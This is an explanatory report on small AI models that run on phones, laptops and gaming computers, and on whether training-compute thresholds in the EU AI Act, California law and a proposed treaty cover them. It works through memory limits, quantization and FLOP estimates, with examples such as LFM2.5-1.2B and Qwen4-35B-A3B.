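# Small AI models that run on laptops and phones, and why thresholds based on training compute may bring them under regulation

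## Small models on personal devices and the laws that count training compute

A local model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone, laptop or desktop computer rather than on a remote server. Several laws and treaty proposals set thresholds for regulating AI models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and some local models now exceed the lowest threshold. One likely example is LFM2.5-1.2B, a language model that Liquid AI released in January 2026. On a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra phone, it needs 719 megabytes of memory and produces about 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5*. The European Commission treats a language model as "general-purpose", and so subject to a set of duties under the EU AI Act, if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and LFM2.5-1.2B probably took about twice that many.

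The estimate uses two figures from the model's download page, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base*. The model has 1.17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and Liquid AI trained it on 28 trillion tokens of text. A common approximation multiplies these two figures together and then by six, which gives 2.0 × 10^23. The result is rough because the approximation suits a slightly different model design and leaves out the later rounds of training, but it is twice the EU threshold. Liquid AI trained the previous generation on 10 trillion tokens, which for a model of the same size would have come to about 7 × 10^22, below the threshold, so the extra data was enough to put the new model over it without any increase in size.

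### Training, running and FLOP

During training, a computer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. When training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and the model is in effect a large file of numbers. Running the model, called inference, means using that file to produce output. This takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a phone producing 70 tokens a second would need about 40,000 years to perform as many operations as it took to train LFM2.5-1.2B. Companies therefore train such models in data centers, even when the models are meant for phones.

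Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single A100 would need about ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP.

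With more and newer chips, a training run of 10^23 FLOP is not a large job. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, reports that training the smaller one took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and 35,000 chip-hours. That would take 64 chips a little over three weeks.

LFM2.5-1.2B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (also called weights), copy them and run them. Hugging Face's *LFM2.5 1.2B Instruct* lists a version compressed for phones as a 736-megabyte file. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article on the reasoning version of the model, notes that the license covers only organizations with up to $10 million in annual revenue, although Liquid AI promised use "without restrictions" in its announcement.

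### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The first to take effect was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. In 2024, the EU adopted its AI Act, which also includes a threshold. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published the fullest early defense of compute thresholds that year.

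Regulators want to know which models are dangerous, but nobody can measure danger easily, and certainly not before the model exists. Training compute is a substitute that a developer can calculate in advance from the planned size of the model and amount of data. A rule can therefore attach conditions to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft. Compute is also a single number that an outsider can check, because a cloud company knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

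The most important property of training compute is that it correlates with capability, though Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this is also the most controversial. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. This also makes the threshold hard to evade, because a developer who uses the same methods but cuts compute to stay under it ends up with a worse model.

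A high threshold also spares startups and universities without a special exemption, because training runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost at $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP training run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. This argument quickly weakens at lower thresholds. At the same rate, a 10^23 FLOP run would cost about $70,000, which a great many organizations could afford, so a threshold at that level no longer separates rich developers from the rest.

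Heim and Koessler called training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. They wanted thresholds to act as a first filter, showing regulators which models to examine. Tests of the model itself would then determine which safety measures it needs. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued that the link between compute and risk was too unstable even for this limited use. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts the filter but argues that the claim "training compute determines capability" is no longer true for the most advanced models, because developers now get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools.

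Heim and Koessler were also writing about large-scale harm from models at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, whereas the EU's 10^23 threshold is meant to identify versatile models rather than dangerous ones. The AI Act places some duties, such as having a copyright policy, on the developers of all general-purpose models, which it defines loosely as models that show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible, so it settled on 10^23 FLOP, which is typical for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The EU's rules therefore cover phone-sized models by design. The threshold is only indicative, so the rules exclude a model above it that can only transcribe speech and include an unusually versatile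 model below it.

### The thresholds on one scale

The lowest thresholds under discussion come from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one threshold for monitoring and another for an outright ban. The highest threshold is in California's SB 53, a 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the revoked US order used the same figure.

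| Training compute above | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | Proposal |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose | In force |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training (Scher and colleagues) | Proposal |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumes "systemic risk": model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports | In force |
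| 10^26 FLOP | California "frontier model": transparency reports, incident reports | In force |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110: reports to the federal government | Revoked |

LFM2.5-1.2B was trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, which puts it above the two lowest thresholds. It would need 5 times as much to reach the proposed ban, 50 times to reach the EU's systemic-risk tier and 500 times to reach California's threshold.

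The Commission's consultation draft suggested a lower EU threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after concluding that the models below that level among its reference examples were research projects by universities and nonprofits, which it did not think representative of what the Act should cover. Even so, when the guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026)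 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### Developer, copy and device

Installing LFM2.5-1.2B on a phone does not make the phone a regulated object in Europe or give its owner legal duties. A rule could apply to the developer who trained a model, to a copy of the model on somebody's device, or to the device itself, and these would be very different kinds of law.

Existing thresholds apply to the developer. California's law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. In the EU the duties fall on the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who downloads and uses the model is not a provider, and someone who modifies it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original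 training compute. For LFM2.5-1.2B, that would take a single A100 over six years.

A rule about copies would restrict who may host, share, possess or run the file. A training compute threshold could define which files the rule covers, but it does not create the restriction or help find the copies. Ansari reviewed the EU, US and UK regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to running a model. Ansari also rates twenty ways of governing models in use, based on evidence from large commercial providers, who can see and refuse a customer's requests. Controls that depend on such a provider become ineffective when the model runs on the user's own hardware.

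Regulating devices would mean restricting the chips themselves, for example through registration, speed caps or built-in monitoring. These rules are usually based on FLOP/s or the number of chips in one place. The revoked US order had a separate reporting requirement for large computing clusters, and Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which are powerful data-center chips, outside monitored facilities. An ordinary phone or laptop has far less computing power than that.

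A training compute threshold by itself regulates developers. It may still affect what people can run at home, because a developer facing new duties might release a model later, change it first, or not release it at all. This indirect effect does not extend to models already in circulation.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that compute thresholds may bring local models under regulation is partly about current law and partly a prediction that the law will extend to smaller models. The case for such an extension also depends on it achieving something. The full argument has seven premises.

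1. Phones and laptops can run models capable enough to concern a regulator. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI could become “lighter” and run on commonly held devices*, a paper from the Canadian government's foresight center, takes this prospect seriously enough to warn that rules aimed only at large models may not be effective.

2. Training these models takes more compute than the lowest thresholds allow. LFM2.5-1.2B suggests that this holds for at least some of them.

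3. Laws in force set thresholds low enough to cover such models, and the exceptions in those laws do not let them out again.

4. As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, and lawmakers will lower their thresholds to keep up. There is good evidence for the falling compute and much less for the response. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move thresholds in either direction. In the EU, France and Germany have pushed to raise the systemic-risk line, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. California's legislature left the matter open, with a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

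5. Authorities can enforce a low threshold on training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, doubt this for an international agreement. They argue that finding hidden computing facilities becomes intractable as the threshold falls, and they leave consumer chips out of their analysis altogether.

6. Rules still have some effect once a model is out, either because duties on the developer shaped what was released or because someone can control the copies.

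7. Training compute picks out the small models that could do harm. Heim and Koessler conceded that some low-compute models might present significant risks, and looked partly to other kinds of regulation to deal with them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) treats low-compute models as a safety problem in their own right. If harm depends mostly on what a small model was trained to do, or on who is using it, a lower threshold would bring in many more harmless models and could still miss the ones that matter.

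## What a phone or laptop can run, and how capable those models are

Whether a phone or laptop can run a model depends mainly on memory. The device has to load the model's parameters into memory, where the processor can reach them quickly, and it needs some extra memory to run the model. A model is locally runnable on a device if the device's memory has room for both. The size of the parameters in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

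Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter, and people who run them at home usually compress them to about 4.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |

A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to a quarter of its size, takes as much memory as an uncompressed model with 8 billion. The larger model is usually still better, so few people run local models at full precision.

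Most of the working memory goes to a cache of intermediate results for every token the model has read or written, which saves the processor from recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. In an August 2025 study of consumer hardware, Epoch AI assumed that a large local model needs about 7 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens, and another 2 GB for the software that runs it. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can produce 20,000 tokens, and the cache would then grow to about 16 GB. Small models need far less memory. LFM2.5-1.2B, for example, uses 719 MB in total on a phone.

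### Quantization

The compression in the table is called quantization. A 16-bit parameter can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit parameter only 16, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. To keep the rounding errors small, it divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group, so that groups of smaller numbers get finer steps. The scales also take up space, so Epoch AI counted 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits rather than the 0.5 that the simple formula gives. The phone version of LFM2.5-1.2B averages about 5 bits per parameter.

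Rounding makes a model's predictions worse, but the loss is usually small down to about 4 bits and grows quickly below that. Epoch AI warned that more extreme quantization tends to reduce quality significantly. Published test scores often come from the uncompressed model, so a 4-bit copy run at home may perform slightly worse than the score suggests.

Quantization does not change a model's training compute, so if a hobbyist compresses a model to fit on a laptop, the copy will be on the same side of every training compute threshold as the original.

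### Why memory also limits speed

To produce each token, the processor has to read all of an ordinary model's parameters from memory. Reading them takes longer than the arithmetic, so speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. Dividing the bandwidth by the model's size in bytes gives a rough upper limit on tokens per second.

In Liquid AI's phone test, a model of about 0.7 GB produced 70 tokens a second, which implies that the phone was reading roughly 50 GB a second. A laptop with a bandwidth of 100 GB a second could produce at most 25 tokens a second from a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters, and about 6 from one with 32 billion. Six tokens a second is close to reading speed, which is fine for a chat, but a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would take almost an hour at that speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming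 graphics card, reads about 1,800 GB a second and could produce the same output in about three minutes.

Data centers have the same problem, but a server can read the parameters once and use them to produce the next token for many people at the same time. A phone has one user and little memory to spare. According to Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an account by an engineer who works on AI for phones, mobile developers rarely process requests together. They sometimes run calculations one after another that a larger chip would run in parallel, because this needs less memory at any one moment.

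A mixture-of-experts model has many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. The processor reads only those few, so the model is as fast as a small one. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory, and the model takes up as much space as a large one.

The newest example for home use is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4, 2026. The model sends each token through 8 of its 256 experts and one shared expert, so it uses about 3.8 billion of its 35 billion main parameters per token (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*). At 4 bits per parameter, the computer reads about 2 GB from memory for each token. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could therefore generate 50 tokens a second, if it had enough memory to hold the whole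 model.

The memory this takes is hard to judge from the model's name, which includes "35B", because the download page of Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion parameters. Most of the difference is a table of about 20.5 billion parameters with entries for short sequences of tokens. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would take about 30 GB and nearly fill an RTX 5090's memory. Yet it can run in 18 GB, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is roughly what the 35 billion main parameters alone would take at 4 bits, probably because software can leave the table in slower storage, since each token needs only a few entries from it. Unsloth's *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF* included a 4-bit version on the day of the release, so users did not have to compress the model themselves.

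### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

"Consumer hardware" covers devices that differ in usable memory by a factor of more than ten.

Phones have the least memory, and an app cannot use all of it. The engineer at Separate Concerns writes that an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can reliably use only about 2 GB, because the operating system shuts down apps that take too much. That is enough for a model with two or three billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, and a short text. Developers also cannot count on phones gaining memory every year. Memory has become expensive, and Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. Few people will install an app that comes with a file of several gigabytes, so download size is also an obstacle.

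Tests on phones can suggest that they have room for larger models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compares phone models on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, both with 12 GB of memory. Its *Consumer Inference Systems* defines a small model as one that fits in 8 GB after quantization, including the cache for 8,000 tokens. That is four times what the engineer would count on, though on phones with more memory. The company's list includes models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, which fit in 8 GB only at around 2 bits per parameter. The 8 GB limit assumes an expensive phone with most of its memory available to the model, so 2 GB is a better guide to what an ordinary app can offer its users.

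Phone makers are in a better position than app developers to run models on phones because they control the chip and the operating system. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google adapted Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in its open Gemma 4 family, to the AI processor in its Pixel phones. On the Pixel 10, the model can plan trips, suggest recipes and control smart home devices without an internet connection.

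Google released Gemma 4 12B, a model for laptops, in June 2026. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it needs at least 16 GB of memory and performs close to the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on benchmarks. Stored at 4 bits each, its parameters take about 6.5 GB, which leaves room for the operating system and a browser. Google intends its 26-billion and 31-billion-parameter models for computers with a dedicated graphics processor.

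A gaming graphics card has its own fast memory, separate from the computer's main memory. Epoch AI calculated that, at 4 bits per parameter, an RTX 4090, with 24 GB, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can hold one of about 40 billion. Larger models can run with some of their parameters in main memory, but much more slowly.

| Device | Memory | Largest practical model at 4 bits |
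|---|---|---|
| App on an ordinary phone | 8 GB, of which about 2 GB usable | 2 to 3 billion parameters |
| Expensive phone under test conditions | 12 GB, of which up to 8 GB usable | about 10 billion |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | about 12 billion |
| Desktop with an RTX 4090 | 24 GB on the card | about 27 billion |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | about 40 billion |

Epoch AI's limits assume only 8,000 tokens of text. A text of 20,000 tokens would need a 16 GB cache, which would lower the limit for an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, unless the user compressed the cache too.

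### Small models at the end of 2026

The Intelligence Index is an overall score that Artificial Analysis gives to models of every size. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Several require the model to work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line.

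Three reports from December 2026 give scores for models that fit on personal devices. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, the best score among open-weight models that use fewer than 4 billion parameters per token. Two days later, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which scored higher. Another Artificial Analysis report (2026) covers a much smaller model, Nanbeige4.3-3B, which had the best score of any open-weight model with fewer than 20 billion parameters in total. The scores for Alibaba's models come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com).

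| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Parameters at 4 bits | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 1.9 GB | 8 |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 4.2 billion | 2.1 GB | 15 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion (2.8 billion) | 7.5 GB | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 30 billion | 15 GB | 6 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36 billion (4 billion) | 18 GB | 14 |
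| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3.8 billion), plus the table | 17.5 GB, plus the table | 25 |

For comparison, Mistral Large 4 scores 26 and GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's current models, scores 28. Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters and would not fit on any device in the previous table, scores 23. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which can run on a gaming computer, is three points below GPT-6 Luna, although it scored 25 at its highest reasoning setting, where it writes the most before answering.

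Size is a poor guide to these scores. Nanbeige4.3-3B has a seventh of the parameters of Meta's Muse Glimmer but scores nine points higher. Small models are still weak on factual knowledge because they have little room to store it. On a test that rewards correct answers and penalizes invented ones, Nanbeige4.3-3B answered 19% correctly and scored −3. Qwen3.8-27B, which is more than six times as large, answered 17% correctly and scored −6.

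A small model's high score may be impractical to reproduce on a phone. Nanbeige4.3-3B, for example, wrote an average of 121,000 tokens for each task in the index. A phone that reads 50 GB a second from memory could run the 4-bit version at about 22 tokens a second, so an average task would take about an hour and a half. It would actually take longer, because the model's looped design sends each token through the same layers more than once. The cache for such a long text would also need more memory than a phone has.

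The separate phone benchmark from Artificial Analysis is more realistic in this respect. It limits the text to 16,000 tokens, counts how often a model runs out of space before finishing, and includes a ranking with a one-minute time limit. Its tasks are also easier, and cover calling a tool correctly, following instructions, recalling facts, and answering science and mathematics questions.

### How far local models are behind the frontier

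Epoch AI's August 2025 study measured how long the abilities of the best AI models take to reach a personal computer. It compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the frontier, meaning the most capable models of any kind at the time. The size limit was 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card and 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted one line to the small models' best scores over time and another to the frontier, and took the average distance between the lines.

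| Measure | What it is | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (2025 version) | Combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by users comparing two answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% and was small enough to run on an RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost less than $2,500 at the time. That same month xAI's Grok 4, then a frontier model, scored 87%.

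Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The lag was longest in the user votes, which is consistent with that warning but does not prove it. Small models were also improving faster than the frontier on this measure. Memory limits are another reason for caution, because EXAONE 4.0 earned its score as a reasoning model and, by Epoch AI's figures, the 32-billion-parameter model would no longer fit on the card with 20,000 tokens of text unless the user also compressed the cache. The study's scores came from existing leaderboards and from developers, so they may not reflect any performance lost in the 4-bit copies.

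Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its work up to October 2026, has no newer version of the consumer-hardware study. The later comparisons cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January, up from three months in the period to October 2025. A stricter definition of catching up raised the four-month figure to six. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber capabilities was six to seven months.

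*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the overall gap between open and closed models at 93 days on December 3. It used the Progress Index, another measure from Artificial Analysis, which uses the same scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

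These results mostly don't apply to laptops, because the leading open models are far too large to run on them. Anyone may download Ergo, for example, but it has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need 550 GB of memory, more than 17 RTX 5090s have combined, so it has to run on a server.

Two scores allow a rough update for smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, it scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The margins of error overlap, and Epoch AI lists the version of Qwen that runs on Alibaba's servers, but a lag of about ten months is within the range of the 2025 study.

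The other data point is Nanbeige4.3-3B, which is close to phone size and scored 281 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 323 in June, so the small model was at least six months behind and probably much more.

### Why personal hardware can be years behind

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that personal hardware trails data centers by years. This is compatible with a lag of 6 to 12 months because the two claims are about different things.

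Brundage compared hardware, and consumer hardware does trail data-center hardware by years in memory. The RTX 5090 came out in 2025 with 32 GB, as much as Nvidia's V100 data-center chip had in 2018. Epoch AI instead compared test scores. Developers have found ways to get better performance from each parameter, so a new small model can match the score of an older, much larger one. Abilities therefore reach personal computers long before data-center hardware does.

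Epoch AI's result applies to the best gaming card on the market, which few people own. An app on an 8 GB phone can use about a sixteenth of that card's memory, or about 2 GB. Nanbeige4.3-3B, the best model in its size class, would take slightly more than that at 4 bits before processing any tokens, so it would not run reliably on such a phone.

How far local models lag also depends on the test. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro consist of short questions with definite answers, and a model can do well on them without working for long. Artificial Analysis now lists both as legacy tests and relies more on agentic tasks, which suit personal hardware badly. An agent may need to write tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, keep a long record in memory and try several approaches at once. A laptop has to do this slowly and mostly in sequence, while a data center can run many copies of a larger model in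 parallel. A local model may be less than a year behind at answering exam questions, but Brundage's estimate is probably closer for running a team of agents overnight.

A regulator may care more about whether local models have passed a fixed level of capability than about how far they are from the frontier. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is one possible reference point. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 19 points below the Alibaba model that fits on a gaming card. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about 8 points apart, so benchmark tuning is unlikely to explain all of the 19-point difference. On this measure, a well-equipped home computer can now run a model clearly more capable than the original GPT-4, whose training compute would put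 it in the EU's highest tier.

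## How much compute it takes to train a small model

Two models of nearly the same size can differ tenfold in training compute. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), an early draft of the EU guidelines, gives the example of a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens using 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LFM2.5-1.2B has almost the same number of parameters, but Liquid AI trained it on 28 trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. On a phone, the two models would need about the same memory and run at about the same speed.

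A smaller model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. In its final guidelines, the European Commission estimates 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 600 million parameters, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^23, and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which is below it.

### Where the formula comes from

The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

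where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the computer runs the token through the model to get a prediction. It multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, it then works back through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four operations per parameter, two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how the parameter should change. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass.

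D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. One developer on the Commission's list had 61 billion tokens of data but trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A training run can therefore cross a threshold without an enormous collection of text.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in a text with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues popularized the formula in a 2020 paper on scaling laws, where they noted that this work is negligible only if the model's layers are wide compared with a twelfth of the text length. Small models have narrow layers, so the formula can underestimate their compute. A model with layers 2,048 numbers wide, trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, could need about a third more. The European Commission repeats Kaplan's condition but replaces the width of the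 layers with the total number of parameters, so almost any language model would meet it.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, as the AI Office defined it in its draft guidelines. The final guidelines give the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but *Thomson* applies the draft's definition to its own mixture-of-experts models. Training a dense model with 35 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model that uses 3.8 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, as Qwen4-35B-A3B roughly does, would take 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP on the same data. Both would need a gaming computer to run, but the dense model would take about nine times as much compute to train.

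### Why developers overtrain small models

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data. They described a model's prediction error, L, with the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from hundreds of training runs. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can increase N only by reducing D, and the researchers found that the error is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

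Small models trained on 20 tokens per parameter would fall far below the EU threshold. A model with 1 billion parameters would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the lowest threshold under discussion. The smallest dense model to reach 10^23 FLOP would have about 29 billion parameters, which is too many for a phone or an ordinary laptop. Small models cross the threshold only because developers now train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). LFM2.5-1.2B was trained on about 24,000.

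Overtraining wastes training compute, because a larger model could have reached a lower error with the same amount. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, enough for a model with 77 billion parameters at the 20-to-1 ratio. But that model would need almost ten times as much compute to produce each token, and even at 4 bits per parameter it would need about 39 GB of memory, more than an RTX 5090 has. The 20-to-1 ratio does not reflect the compute and memory needed to run a model. A developer who wants a model to fit on a phone has to limit the number of parameters, and can then improve the model only with more data, better data or better methods.

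*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the Chinchilla equation to models that try each problem several times. The researchers used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and gave each the same amount of compute for answering. The budget for their main forecasts allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters, or 70 attempts by one with 1 billion. On eight sets of tasks, the best choice was consistently a much smaller and more heavily overtrained model than Chinchilla's ratio would give. The researchers then trained some models of this kind, which did better than models trained at the standard ratio.

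This result probably overstates the case for overtraining in ordinary use. Roberts and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, but repeated attempts help only when somebody can recognize the correct one. All their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so their forecasts for training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP are a long extrapolation. They also noted that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, although the advantage of overtraining remained after fine-tuning.

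### Small models compared with the thresholds

The table applies the formula to models whose parameter and token counts are known. The European Commission chose widely used models with roughly 1 billion parameters as its reference models, but does not name them.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reference model | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
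| EU reference model | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| EU reference model | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3,800 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| EU reference model | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 12,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| EU reference model | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| EU reference model | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
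| Chinchilla, for comparison | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |

All but one of these models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and none took as much as 10^24. Llama 3 8B fits on a laptop, but it took more compute to train than Chinchilla, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

The formula also gives the amount of data a dense model of a given size needs to reach each threshold.

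| Parameters | Tokens to reach 10^23 | Tokens to reach 10^24 | Tokens to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion | 1,667 trillion |
| 4 billion | 4.2 trillion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion | 21 trillion | 208 trillion |
| 12 billion (ordinary laptop) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 139 trillion |
| 40 billion (RTX 5090) | 0.4 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 42 trillion |

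A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount of data in the first table, crosses 10^23 FLOP if it has more than about 460 million parameters, 10^24 if it has more than 4.6 billion, and 10^25 if it has more than 46 billion.

An up-to-date phone model will therefore often be above the EU threshold but below the next one. Even a model with 3 billion parameters, about the largest an app on an ordinary phone can run, would have to be trained on 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^24.

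Training a laptop model already takes close to 10^24 FLOP. A 12-billion-parameter model would exceed that if trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so it would affect ordinary laptop models even though it is about superhuman AI.

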